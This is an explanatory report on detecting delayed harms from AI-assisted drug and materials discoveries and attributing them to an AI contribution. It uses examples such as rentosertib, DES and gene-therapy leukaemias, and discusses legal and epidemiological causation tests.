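# Detecting and attributing delayed harms from AI-assisted scientific discoveries

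## What AI-assisted discoveries are and why their harms may appear late

An AI-assisted discovery is a drug, material, process or finding for which an AI system did part of the scientific work. For a drug, the system may have identified the protein to act on, designed the molecule, or ranked candidates by their likely toxicity. People did the rest, which usually means the synthesis, animal studies and trials.

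A delayed harm is damage that appears, or that anyone can recognise, only years after a patient first took a drug or a builder installed a material. This delay is called the latency. Such harms are much older than AI. The new difficulty is that nobody may remember or have recorded what the AI system did by the time a harm appears ten or twenty years later. As of December 2026, nobody had traced a documented late harm to an AI-assisted discovery, but this is weak reassurance because hardly any of these products had been in use long enough for such harms to appear.

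### Where AI enters the work

The Westlake University biologist Huang Jing said in 刘's *热点回应丨我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* (2026), an interview for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that drug developers often use AI for only one step of early research, such as improving a known compound against a known target. The AI contribution is the step that the AI performed, and each step can introduce a different kind of hazard.

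Harm can start with the choice of target, the molecule in the body (usually a protein) that a drug acts on. AI systems search genetic data, tissue measurements and published papers for proteins whose activity goes along with a disease. If the protein also has an unnoticed role elsewhere in the body, every drug that blocks it will cause trouble, however well chemists make it. New targets carry most of this risk, because no earlier drug has shown what years of blocking the protein do to people. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and pharmaceutical scientist Sarfaraz Niazi describe a hypothetical Alzheimer's drug whose mechanism looks convincing in a model but which nobody has validated in humans. They argue that only a real trial could settle whether it works.

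Designing the molecule creates other hazards. The compound may bind to an unintended protein, or the liver may turn it into something reactive. Design software improves the properties it scores, but other properties can change unchecked. Even a property the designers wanted can cause harm. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports that Generate Biomedicines describes its asthma antibody as "optimized using AI" to bind tightly and last a long time in the body, so that patients need a shot only every six months. A patient who reacts badly to such a drug cannot quickly stop being exposed to it.

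Materials scientists use similar tools. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published some 380,000 crystal structures that their GNoME system predicted to be stable. "Stable" here means that a compound should not break down into competing compounds, according to a calculation that leaves out heat. The calculation does not test how a material would hold up under thirty years of weather and load.

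When AI predicts toxicity or durability, it may miss a hazard but does not create one. Developers train toxicity models on compounds whose effects are already known, so the predictions are least reliable for unfamiliar compounds, which are often the ones a design model has just produced. Durability models are also limited by their data, which come largely from accelerated tests that use a few weeks of heat and humidity to simulate decades of service. If the real failure comes from a process that heat does not speed up, the test will miss it, and so will any model trained on the results. A confident prediction of safety can also lead a team to skip an experiment that would have caught the problem.

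The use of AI in drug manufacturing gets less attention. *利好来了，中国首款，超级赛道传来大消息* (2026), a *Securities Times* (证券时报) report on Chinese drug companies, lists predicting a drug's crystal form and choosing its factory synthesis route among current uses. Both can matter for safety. In 1998, two years after the HIV drug ritonavir was launched, a new crystal form turned up in production and dissolved so poorly that the maker had to stop selling the capsules. A new synthesis route can leave an impurity that the old quality tests were not designed to detect.

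The last place is data analysis, where AI reads scans, sorts trial results or codes reports of side effects. An error here hides the product's effects without changing the product itself. 证券时报 also reports that Fosun Pharma has put more than 25 AI projects into operation, ranging from target prediction to side-effect monitoring. A company could thus rely on AI both to develop a drug and to monitor it, and if the two systems had learned from the same data, they might well miss the same problems.

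### What had reached people by December 2026

An early approved use with an AI contribution involved baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis pill that had been on the US market since 2018. In February 2020 Peter Richardson and colleagues, most of them at the London company BenevolentAI, proposed it for COVID-19 in a letter to *The Lancet*. They had searched the company's knowledge graph for approved drugs that block AAK1, a protein that helps viruses enter cells. The graph is a database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases that machine learning helps to extract from the literature. After trials, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised emergency use in November 2020 and gave full approval for certain hospitalised adults in May 2022.

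Chemists had made baricitinib years before AI helped identify it as a treatment for COVID-19, so the AI contribution was a new use rather than a new molecule. A new use exposes a new group of patients to the drug's existing risks. Baricitinib's US label warns of serious infections, cancers and blood clots. COVID-19 patients take it for at most two weeks, which probably limits the danger, but at the end of 2026 the earliest of them were only about six years past treatment.

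China has gone further with a new molecule. In late July 2026, its regulator conditionally approved a COVID-19 pill from Westlake University and its spin-off company, according to 东方财富网's *国家药监局批准4款创新药上市* (2026). Conditional approval lets a company sell a drug while it gathers further evidence. Diario del Pueblo's *China aprueba la comercialización del primer fármaco innovador asistido por IA* (2026), from the Spanish edition of the *People's Daily*, gives the drug's name as Mprosevir and describes how the team found it. The researchers began with a DNA-encoded library, a mixture of 49 billion compounds in which a DNA tag identifies each one. Screening left just over 100 candidates. An AI model cut these to nine for the chemists to make and test, and six strongly blocked the viral enzyme. Huang told 刘 that over the next two years the team fed its experimental results back into the model and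 used the new predictions to plan the next round. The work took three and a half years from first discovery to the end of the trials.

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) puts the agency's decision in mid-March 2027.

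Rentosertib is further from the market, but AI had a larger part in it. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs, by blocking a protein called TNIK. Xu and colleagues, who published the Phase 2a trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, credit generative AI with both the target and the molecule. They gave 71 patients the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the side effects that most often made patients stop treatment. On 9 September 2026 the developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced the first dose in Phase 3, the large trial that normally precedes an application for approval. Insilico plans to enrol 320 participants at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks of treatment, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药*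 (2026), a summary of the company's stock-exchange notice.

Few other AI-discovered drugs have come this far. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) notes that AI drugs have tended to do better than conventional ones in Phase 1 but that the advantage may not last, and that Verge Genomics's candidate for the nerve disease ALS failed to get past an early trial. Only the candidates that succeed matter here, because a drug that fails in trials will not harm the public twenty years later.

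### A label without a settled meaning

Sources disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics, a US company, found the compound, and Takeda bought it in a deal worth about $6 billion. World Pharma Today's *ai crafted pill succeeds trials of plaque psoriasis patients* gives AI part of the credit in its headline, and Dermatology Times describes an "AI-assisted design" that let chemists predict how well a compound would fit the pocket of its target enzyme, TYK2. But Peter Tummino, Nimbus's president of research and development, told the trade publication PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use", as quoted by AIAIAI.FYI. Nimbus had assessed more than 13,000 compounds using machine learning and physics-based simulation, which calculates from physical laws how tightly a molecule should bind. Computational chemists were running such simulations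 long before the current wave of AI.

The same product can also be labelled AI-assisted in one account and not in another. *创历年新高，位居全国前列！杭州今年第5个1类创新药获批* (高 and 刘, 2026), an early August report on a Hangzhou news site about the Westlake pill's approval, credited the DNA-encoded library and did not mention AI. A month later, national newspapers celebrated the pill as China's first AI-assisted original drug. Both accounts are accurate, though incomplete. But an investigator in 2040 who had only the first would have no reason to look for an AI model.

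Knowing what the AI contributed to a drug is more useful for tracing a harm than knowing whether the drug is called "AI-discovered." Suppose zasocitinib caused some slow damage because it blocks TYK2. Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu, on sale since 2022, blocks the same enzyme, so its users should be harmed too, and the cause would be a target that drug makers already knew about. If only zasocitinib's users fell ill, investigators would suspect the molecule itself, and the software that helped select it would become relevant.

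### Four reasons for delay

Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, typically appears 20 to 50 years after a person breathes in asbestos fibres. No trial of ordinary length can catch an effect that slow. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Takeda’s Phase 3 Zasocitinib Studies Show High Skin Clearance Rates* reports side effects through week 24, chiefly colds, other respiratory infections and acne, but people with psoriasis may take the pill for decades. Rentosertib is meant for patients with pulmonary fibrosis, who have typically survived only three to five years after diagnosis. A harm that takes fifteen years to develop might therefore never appear in them, and would emerge only if doctors began giving the drug to people with longer to live.

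Materials can also degrade slowly while looking sound. In 1974 the roof over a school swimming pool in Stepney, London, collapsed less than ten years after construction because the high-alumina cement in its beams had gradually changed crystal structure and lost strength.

A harm may appear quickly in those it affects but be so rare that it goes unnoticed until many people have used the product. The antibiotic chloramphenicol, on sale from 1949, destroys the bone marrow of roughly one patient in every 25,000 to 40,000. Trials can miss such harms because they include too few patients. If the true risk of a harm is *p* per patient, the chance that *n* patients all escape it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, so a trial in which nobody suffers the harm can rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks greater than 3/*n*. Takeda's results for zasocitinib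 cover nearly 3,000 patients. Even if all of them had taken the drug (some took a placebo or a rival pill) and none had suffered a given harm, the risk could still be one in 1,000, or 1,000 injuries among a million users. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 would have a 74% chance of not appearing among them at all. For the 320 participants in the rentosertib trial, the limit is about one in 107, even if all of them get the drug. These figures apply only to harms that appear during the trial, and adding patients would not reveal a harm that starts five years after it ends.

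Finally, there may be no test for the hazard when the product goes on sale. The allergy drug terfenadine reached US pharmacies in 1985, years before pharmacologists learned that it could block hERG, a channel in heart muscle, and cause fatal heart rhythms. Drug companies now routinely screen for hERG blocking, and toxicity models include it. A model trained in 1985 could not have included it, because its training data would have contained nothing about it. Today's models must have similar gaps, and nobody can yet say where they are.

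AI may lengthen some of these delays indirectly. Epstein and Niazi, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, expect companies to press for shorter or smaller trials as discovery speeds up. Partly for this reason, they want monitoring to continue after approval. Shorter trials would miss more of the slow harms, and smaller trials would miss more of the rare ones, so more harms would emerge only after the public had been exposed.

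### Detection and attribution

Detection means noticing that a harm is occurring more often than expected. It requires a count of the harms, an estimate of how many people or structures were exposed, and an expected rate for comparison. Attribution means tracing the harm to its cause, first to a product and then to the decision that gave the product its harmful property. For an AI-assisted discovery, the investigator must also find out whether an AI system had any part in that decision.

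Investigators can detect a harm without being able to fully attribute it. In 1989 American doctors noticed a cluster of patients with severe muscle pain and abnormal blood counts. Investigators soon linked the illness to supplements of the amino acid L-tryptophan, and then to a single manufacturer, Showa Denko of Japan. The company had recently switched to a new strain of bacteria to make it and cut back a purification step. The two changes overlapped in time, and nobody ever settled which one was to blame.

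Almost all the evidence on detecting and attributing delayed harms comes, like that case, from products that people made without AI. The evidence on detection applies more safely to AI-assisted products than the evidence on attribution, because a register of patients or a count of failed beams works the same way whoever or whatever designed the product. To attribute older failures, investigators could look for a chemist's notebook or question the engineer who had chosen the cement. An AI contribution leaves a comparable trace only if somebody kept the model and its inputs and outputs.

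## The reasoning needed to trace a harm to an AI contribution

Suppose that in 2040 an investigator finds more cases of liver failure than expected among users of a drug that an AI system helped to design. The AI contribution would count as a cause only if three things were true: the drug caused the liver failures (the product link); it did so through a particular property, such as a tendency to break down into something that damages liver cells (the property link); and it had that property because of what the AI system did (the AI link).

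The claim that an AI model's contribution to a drug harmed patients fails if any link in the causal chain is wrong. The molecule may be harmless, and a contaminant from the factory may have injured the patients. Or the molecule may be toxic because of a chemical group that the chemists had chosen before they used any model.

### What evidence each link needs

The product link involves two questions, whether an agent can cause a disease at all and whether it did so in a particular person. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) calls these general and specific causation. To answer them, according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for American judges, exposure scientists estimate how much of a substance entered the body, and epidemiologists compare disease rates in exposed and unexposed groups. Toxicologists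 use animals and cells to work out what dose does harm, and how. A known mechanism helps show whether a statistical association is causal, and human data help show whether an effect in rats carries over to people.

Toxicologists also supply most of the evidence for the property link. The toxicology guide in the National Academies manual includes the question of how a compound's chemical structure relates to its toxicity. The most useful evidence comes from comparing substances that differ in only one property, such as batches with and without an impurity, or the drug and a closely related molecule that lacks the suspect chemical group. The L-tryptophan investigators had no such comparison because the two manufacturing changes overlapped.

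To establish the AI link, an investigator has to find out what the model produced, what people did with it, and what they would have done without it. A provenance record can show the first two but not the third. The investigator has to infer that from the team's other projects, from what rival companies were making at the time, or, if the model was kept, from rerunning it with an input changed.

Records of the intermediate steps are also better at ruling out a cause than at proving one. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) considers a medicine that raises a child's chance of good health from one third to two thirds. Those figures alone put the probability that a healthy child who took the medicine owes her health to it anywhere between 0.5 and 1. Even if researchers could observe an unlimited series of similar steps between medicine and health, and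 all of them went as expected, the lower limit might rise only to 0.58. But a step that went the wrong way can bring the probability down to zero. Similarly, logs showing that a model never processed a compound would rule out that model as a cause, but if they showed that the model ranked the compound first, the chemists might still have chosen it anyway.

### From a raised risk to a probability

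Epidemiologists have a formula for the product link. Suppose that 100 in every million people develop a liver disease each year, but 150 in every million users of a drug do. The relative risk (RR), which is the rate among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed, is 1.5. If the users would otherwise have been like everyone else, 100 of their 150 cases would have occurred anyway and the drug accounts for the other 50. For a sick user about whom nothing else is known, the probability that the drug was the cause is 50/150, or 33%. In general, if the background rate is *r*, the users' rate is RR × *r* and the excess is (RR − 1) × *r*, so

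probability of causation = (RR − 1) × *r* / (RR × *r*) = (RR − 1)/RR.

An RR of 3 gives 67%. An RR of 2 gives exactly 50%, which is why courts have often looked for a doubled risk.

The formula estimates whether this patient would have fallen ill without the drug. Lawyers call this the but-for test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. The computer scientist Judea Pearl expressed it mathematically as the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both the exposure and the harm did occur.

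*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows that the probability of necessity equals (RR − 1)/RR under two assumptions. The first is no confounding, meaning users and non-users would have had the same rate of disease if nobody had taken the drug. The second is that the drug never prevents the disease. If it protects some people and injures others, the two effects partly cancel out in the statistics, and the formula gives only a minimum.

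Confounding can make the formula badly wrong, as Tian and Pearl show with an invented lawsuit over a painkiller. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 people on the drug die, against 14 of every 1,000 without it, so the formula gives 2/16, or 12.5%. Outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users die and 28 of every 1,000 non-users. Among 2,000 of these patients, half of them users, 30 die. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken it, and the non-users already account for all 28. Both of the users who died would therefore have lived without the drug, so the true probability is 100%. The formula fails because terminally ill patients in this imaginary population avoid the drug. Tian and Pearl contrived the numbers, but doctors do steer frail patients away from some real drugs.

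The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised another objection in the late 1980s that matters particularly for delayed harms. A drug may cause a disease in someone who would never have had it, or it may bring forward a disease that would have come later anyway. Courts count both as causation (Höfler, 2005, *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*), but the formula largely misses cases that were only brought forward. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. In one pair, the exposed twin dies first and the unexposed twin dies later, before the study ends. In the other pair, both survive. Each group has one death, so the RR is 1 and the formula gives zero, although the exposure hastened the only death among the exposed.

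The gap can be large. Suppose 100 people in an exposed group have developed a cancer by the end of a 20-year study, and 80 of them would have done so by then without the drug. The RR is 1.25 and the formula gives 20%. If the drug also brought the cancer forward in 50 of those 80, it contributed to 70 of the 100 cases. A real study could not show how many cases the drug brought forward. Höfler notes that estimating this number would take a biological model of how the disease progresses, and that such models are rare. *Causal models in epidemiology* therefore concludes that the standard methods generally underestimate the share of cases related to the exposure, by an unknown amount.

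Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, complained that this error had become so common among expert witnesses that it had entered judicial precedents and legislation. The legal blog Schachtman Law replies that such objections are only "potentially true", that the burden of proof stays with the party asserting causation, and that researchers can adapt their studies where there is serious evidence of latency or of unusually susceptible groups. Recording when each person fell ill helps, because it can show that the disease comes earlier among exposed people. But *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* extends the criticism to statistics that account for timing, so accurate dates of illness do not remove the problem.

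If confounding is under control, a high relative risk (RR) supports the product link, but a low one does not refute it. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, likewise argues that causation may be more likely than not even when the RR is below 2.

### Multiplying the links

Dawid and colleagues prove that when a cause acts only through a chain of intermediate steps, it affects the outcome only if every step affects the next. If the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) similarly multiplies the probability of causation by the probability of exposure when a patient may never have taken the drug.

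The numbers in this example of the liver case are invented. An RR of 3 gives the product link a probability of 0.67. If the drug was the cause, toxicologists are 90% confident that the toxic breakdown product did the damage. If it did, then based on the records, there is a 50% chance that the molecule would have lacked this property without the AI contribution. The probability that all three links hold is 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.30. Civil courts in the English-speaking world generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not (a probability above 0.5). The claim that the drug caused the injury meets that standard at 0.67, but the claim that the AI contribution caused it does not, at 0.30.

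Better epidemiology alone would not make the claim about the AI more likely than not, since even an RR of 10 would raise the overall probability only to about 0.41. With the original figures for the drug and its property, the AI link would need a probability above 0.83 to bring the total above 0.5. Still, a total of 0.30 would be ample reason for the developer to check every other molecule the model had designed.

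The calculation is only a guide. Evidence about one link often changes another, and a known mechanism can limit how probable the product link is. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) gives an example in which an exposure raises the chance of an intermediate condition from 2.5% to 25%, and that condition raises the chance of the final outcome from 10% to 90%. If the intermediate condition is ignored, the probability of causation is at least 0.60, with no useful upper limit. Taking it into account lowers the upper limit to 0.76. Tian and Pearl themselves call the probability of necessity too crude for events with several stages. Courts might not multiply the probabilities at all, since jurors often decide each element of a claim separately. If the AI link had a probability of 0.6, each of the three links would pass on its own, although the chance that all of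 them held would be only 0.36.

### Hard cases for the AI link

Sometimes a human chemist would have made the same molecule without the AI system. The AI contribution then fails the but-for test, because the harm would have happened anyway, even though the model designed the molecule. The same problem arises in law when one fire burns down a house shortly before another would have. Neither fire passes the but-for test, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts hold whoever started the first fire liable and not whoever started the second. Taking timing into account can resolve the problem. If the AI system brought the drug to market three years sooner than the chemist would have, it made a difference to the people whom the drug injured in those three years, and perhaps to nobody afterwards. A rival's independent patent on the same compound would be good evidence that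 chemists were about to find it.

When an AI system proposes 1,000 candidates and a person picks one, both the list and the choice may pass the but-for test. In the Encyclopedia's account, a later human act breaks the causal chain only if, among other conditions, the person was highly culpable, usually by intending the harm or recklessly risking it, so a chemist who chooses in good faith does not break it. How common the harmful property was on the list matters more. If 900 of the candidates had it, almost any choice would have led to the same harm, and the model explains most of what happened. If only the chosen candidate had it, the choice explains more. An investigator would therefore need records of the 999 rejected candidates, which a company has little commercial reason to keep. For the Westlake pill, the roles were partly reversed, since the model narrowed the list instead of proposing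 it.

When a toxicity model wrongly clears a compound, the team loses a chance to stop it, although the model has not changed the molecule. Tracing the harm to the model therefore means asking whether a correct warning would have prevented it. The Encyclopedia discusses a similar case, in which a sailor drowns after someone has destroyed the boat's life preserver. The preserver would have helped only if someone had thought to use it, thrown it in time and got it close enough. Here, the team would have had to believe the warning, drop the compound and replace it with something safer. If each step had a 70% chance of happening, given the steps before it, the warning would have prevented the harm about 34% of the time.

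An AI prediction can also contribute to a harm by leading a team to skip a laboratory test. The prediction removes a safeguard, much like a person who stops a lifeguard from saving a swimmer, whom the law often treats as a cause of the drowning. An investigator would still have to show that the team would otherwise have run the test and that the test would have revealed the hazard. A month-long rat study would probably not reveal a cancer that takes fifteen years to develop, so for many delayed harms the missing test would have made no difference. Even a correct prediction can contribute to a harm in this way. If a model correctly predicts that a compound is safe for the heart, the team may skip a general toxicity study that would have shown liver damage.

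The but-for test fails in cases of overdetermination, where each of several causes was enough on its own. Suppose two models and a senior chemist all recommended a compound, and any one recommendation would have sent it into development. Removing any one of them would not have changed the result, so none passes the test. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposes the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") instead, which counts something as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm and would not have been enough without it. All three recommendations qualify. Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, doubts that NESS works as a general account of causation. He adds that a court makes a legal decision when it replaces the but-for test with another, so even "factual" causation is partly a matter of law.

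Overlapping failures of safety checks are harder still. Suppose a company rejects a compound only if two models both flag it, and both miss the hazard. Correcting only one model would not have led the company to reject the compound. According to the Encyclopedia, courts usually impose no liability for failures to act that overlap in this way, although they do for overlapping acts. But if both models missed the hazard because of the same gap in their training data, that gap passes the but-for test even though neither model's error does.

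### Compared with what?

Many of these answers depend on what would have taken the AI's place. The but-for test requires an investigator to imagine events without the AI contribution, but it does not specify what to put there instead. Medical researchers face a similar choice when they decide whether to compare a new drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Höfler notes that the two kinds of trial measure different effects.

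Suppose a toxicity model cleared a compound that later damaged patients' livers. Suppose also that a routine laboratory test would have had a 60% chance of stopping the compound, and the best model then available an 80% chance. These invented figures show how much the estimate of the model's contribution to the harm can change depending on which alternative it is compared with, even when the facts stay the same.

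| What replaces the AI's prediction | Chance that the harm would have been avoided |
|---|---|
| No AI, and no other test | 0% |
| Ordinary practice: the routine laboratory test | 60% |
| A better AI: the best model then available | 80% |

"No AI" is an awkward comparator when the AI contribution was large. Without AI there might have been no rentosertib, for example, in which case the AI contribution would be a cause of every injury and every benefit from the drug. That would be true but not very informative. Similarly, in the Encyclopedia's example, Henry VIII's obesity was probably necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada, but few people would call it a cause. "A better AI" is an unfair comparator if it includes knowledge that nobody had at the time. A model that screened for hERG blocking would have been unfair in this way in 1985.

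*Contrastive causation in the law* (Broadbent, 2010) proposes that the law should choose what to compare the defendant's conduct with, and that evidence should then settle whether the conduct made a difference relative to that comparator. It argues that courts already rely on such comparisons implicitly. The right comparator depends on why someone is asking. In a negligence claim, ordinary careful practice is the natural comparator, whereas a developer deciding what to repair would learn more from comparing the model with an improved one.

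### Cause and blame

People can see an AI system as a larger cause of a harm than a human while blaming the two about equally. In an experiment reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated an AI higher on average than a human as a cause of the outcome (73 against 60), but blamed the two almost equally (65 against 62). These ratings are averaged over three versions of the scenario, and the difference between the AI and the human varied considerably across versions.

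*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) summarises a psychological model by Malle and colleagues in which blame for an unintended outcome depends partly on whether someone had a duty to prevent it and was able to. Someone can cause a harm without having had either the duty or the ability to prevent it. Terfenadine's developers put a dangerous drug on the market, but nobody could fairly blame them for a hazard that was still unknown. Conversely, a team that skips a required test has been careless even if the test would have found nothing.

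Deciding who pays is a separate question, because an AI system has no money. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can assign some to the AI and when they cannot. It relates this comparison to the worry that the nearest human operator will bear too much of the responsibility. If the law does not let jurors assign fault to the software, they have to divide it among the remaining people and companies, even though the causes of the harm are the same.

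## Case reports and reporting databases for medicines

Doctors and patients often supply the first evidence for the product link. They notice an illness, suspect a medicine and report it to a journal or a regulator. A written account of one such patient is called a case report. Regulators also pool these accounts in databases and use software to find drugs that are reported unusually often with a particular illness. Both methods work well for reactions that follow a dose within days or weeks. They have also detected some harms that took years to appear, but mostly when something about the illness pointed to the cause.

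### The DES daughters

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic oestrogen that British chemists first made in 1938. According to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018), the FDA approved it for several hormonal complaints in 1941 and for preventing miscarriage in 1947. A randomised trial published in 1953 showed that it did not prevent miscarriage, yet doctors kept prescribing it to pregnant women for almost two more decades. The trial could not have revealed the worst harm, because it appeared only when the babies reached their teens.

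Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston saw seven young women with adenocarcinoma of the vagina, mostly of a rare type called clear cell. The hospital had never before diagnosed such a cancer in women of that age (Sestili, *Genital Tract Anomalies and Cancer in Females Exposed in Utero to Diethylstilbestrol*). The gynaecologist Arthur Herbst and his colleagues interviewed the patients' mothers. One mother said she had taken diethylstilbestrol (DES) during the pregnancy and wondered whether it was connected to the cancer.

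Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and the epidemiologist David Poskanzer then ran a case-control study, which compares the past exposures of people who have a disease with those of people who do not. They added an eighth patient from elsewhere. According to Arizona State University's *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, they matched each patient with four women without the cancer, born at the same hospital within five days of her. They asked the mothers of all 40 women about drugs, smoking, X-rays, bleeding and earlier miscarriages. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the other 32 had. Seven of the eight groups therefore had exactly one mother who had taken the drug. If DES were unrelated to the cancer, the chance that she would be the patient's mother in all seven groups would be (1/5)^7, or about 1 in 78,000.

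Doctors gave DES mainly to women who were bleeding during pregnancy or had miscarried before, so these problems, rather than the drug, might have caused their daughters' cancers. Both problems were more common among the patients' mothers than among the control mothers. But some control mothers who had not taken DES had also bled or miscarried, and their daughters did not have the cancer.

The study, whose patients were 15 to 22 years old, came out in April 1971, and another team confirmed the result within months. The FDA warned against using DES in pregnancy that year, 24 years after approving it to prevent miscarriage. A registry that grew out of the study held nearly 500 cases by 1981 and about 700 by 2014.

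The discovery owed much to luck. Seven of the eight patients came to one hospital. If they had gone to seven different hospitals, each case might have remained a curiosity. Their mothers were also alive and remembered a prescription from about twenty years earlier. Such evidence disappears with time, and the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer* warns that it may now be impossible in most cases to confirm whether a woman took the drug. Nobody had counted the users. Sestili reports an estimate of 500,000 to 2 million women, while UChicago Medicine puts the number in the United States at 4.8 million. Companies had sold DES under dozens of names, so a daughter could often show that the drug had caused her cancer but not which company had made the pills her mother took. This became a central problem in the lawsuits.

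### Why common diseases hide a harm

A signature harm is an illness so rare without the exposure, or so marked by it, that a single case points to the cause. Clear cell cancer in a young woman is an example. The National Cancer Institute puts the risk for DES daughters, women exposed to diethylstilbestrol (DES) in the womb, at about 40 times that of other women, although only about 1 in 1,000 of them developed the cancer. With a relative risk (RR) of 40, the formula (RR − 1)/RR gives 97.5%, so DES very probably caused the disease in any one exposed patient.

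The mothers' own risk was much harder to detect. *Long-term cancer risk in women given diethylstilbestrol (DES) during pregnancy* (2001) combined two groups of women and found a modest rise in breast cancer among those who had taken the drug (RR 1.27). The formula now gives an attributable share of only 21%, so roughly four in five of the exposed women with breast cancer would have had it anyway. A doctor looking at one tumour could not tell whether DES had caused it.

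Suppose, for illustration, that 100 in every 1,000 women would develop breast cancer without DES. A relative risk of 1.27 would add 27 cases per 1,000 mothers who took the drug, compared with about one case of clear cell cancer per 1,000 exposed daughters. The rise in breast cancer, which no doctor could have spotted in the clinic, may therefore have harmed many more people. Herbst's team needed only eight patients with clear cell cancer to find the link to DES. If one woman in ten had taken the drug, a case-control study would need roughly 2,800 women with breast cancer, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size.

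After more than fifty years of research, researchers still disagree about whether daughters of women who took diethylstilbestrol while pregnant have a higher risk of breast cancer. Some American studies found about twice the usual risk after age 40, though a later follow-up found a smaller increase. In *Cancer risk after in utero exposure to diethylstilbestrol*, Boekel, Verloop and colleagues (2025) followed 12,249 exposed Dutch women and found clear cell cancer of the vagina at 49 times the expected rate, but breast cancer, which is more common, at only 1.03 times.

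The same would hold for a drug designed by an AI system. Doctors might well notice an unusual tumour after a handful of cases, but they would have little reason to suspect a drug that raised the rate of heart attacks by a quarter. They can miss even a doubling. The painkiller rofecoxib had been on the market for five years when Merck withdrew it in 2004, because a randomised trial had shown that it roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes.

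### Tumours that contain the product's DNA

Some gene therapies leave physical evidence in the patient's cells. Doctors use a disabled virus, called a vector, to carry a working gene into the cells, and many vectors insert themselves into the DNA at a different place in each cell. A cell's descendants inherit the insertion, so if a tumour grows from one treated cell, all the tumour's cells carry the vector in the same place. Investigators can sequence the DNA on either side of the vector to find out whether the tumour came from a treated cell and which genes the vector is next to.

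From 1999, doctors in Paris used gene therapy to treat ten boys with a severe inherited immune deficiency. Four developed leukaemia 31 to 68 months later. Childhood leukaemia is so rare that four cases in ten patients already gave strong reason to suspect the therapy. Sequencing then showed that in three of the four, the vector had inserted itself near LMO2, a gene that can drive this type of leukaemia, and had activated it. These insertions were evidence for both the product link and the property link.

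Developers redesigned their vectors to make this less likely, but it still happens. In 2024, doctors reported that 7 of 67 boys given Skysona, a gene therapy for a fatal brain disease, had developed blood cancers 14 to 92 months after treatment. In five of the six patients with suitable data, the dominant group of abnormal cells had the vector inserted at MECOM, another gene with a known role in leukaemia. Because such cancers can take years to appear, the FDA asks developers to follow recipients of these therapies for up to 15 years.

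Sequencing can also show that a product probably did not cause a cancer. One patient in a trial of a sickle cell therapy developed leukaemia more than five years after treatment, and the leukaemia cells contained the vector. But the vector had inserted into VAMP4, a gene with no known role in cancer, and had barely changed the activity of nearby genes. The investigators concluded in 2021 that it was very unlikely to have caused the leukaemia. The same year, the company uniQure examined a liver tumour from a man who had received its haemophilia therapy. It found inserted vector DNA in only 0.027% of the cells in the sample, at scattered positions, so the tumour had not grown from a cell with an insertion.

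Ordinary drugs seldom leave a trace comparable to a vector's insertion into a cell's DNA. One exception is aristolochic acid, a plant poison in some herbal remedies, which produces a characteristic pattern of mutations in tumours of the urinary tract. A pill that causes harm by blocking a protein for ten years would probably leave no such trace. Even the clearest insertion in a leukaemia cell's DNA identifies only the product, and can't show whether a person or a model chose the vector's design.

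### From a report to a signal

For most drugs, then, regulators have to rely on counts of spontaneous reports, which are accounts of suspected side effects that clinicians, patients or companies send in outside any planned study. American rules give companies 15 days to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected. Staff remove duplicates and translate each report into standard terms, so that "liver failure" and "hepatic failure" are counted together. National centres then share their reports with VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, which covers more than 100 countries.

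Software regularly searches these databases for suspicious pairs of drug and illness. Specialists read the reports behind each pair and check, for example, what else the patient was taking and whether the illness improved when the drug was stopped. If the connection looks plausible, they have a signal. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* (2025) defines a signal, in essence, as information suggesting a new causal link that is likely enough to justify checking. Regulators then try to confirm the signal in other data.

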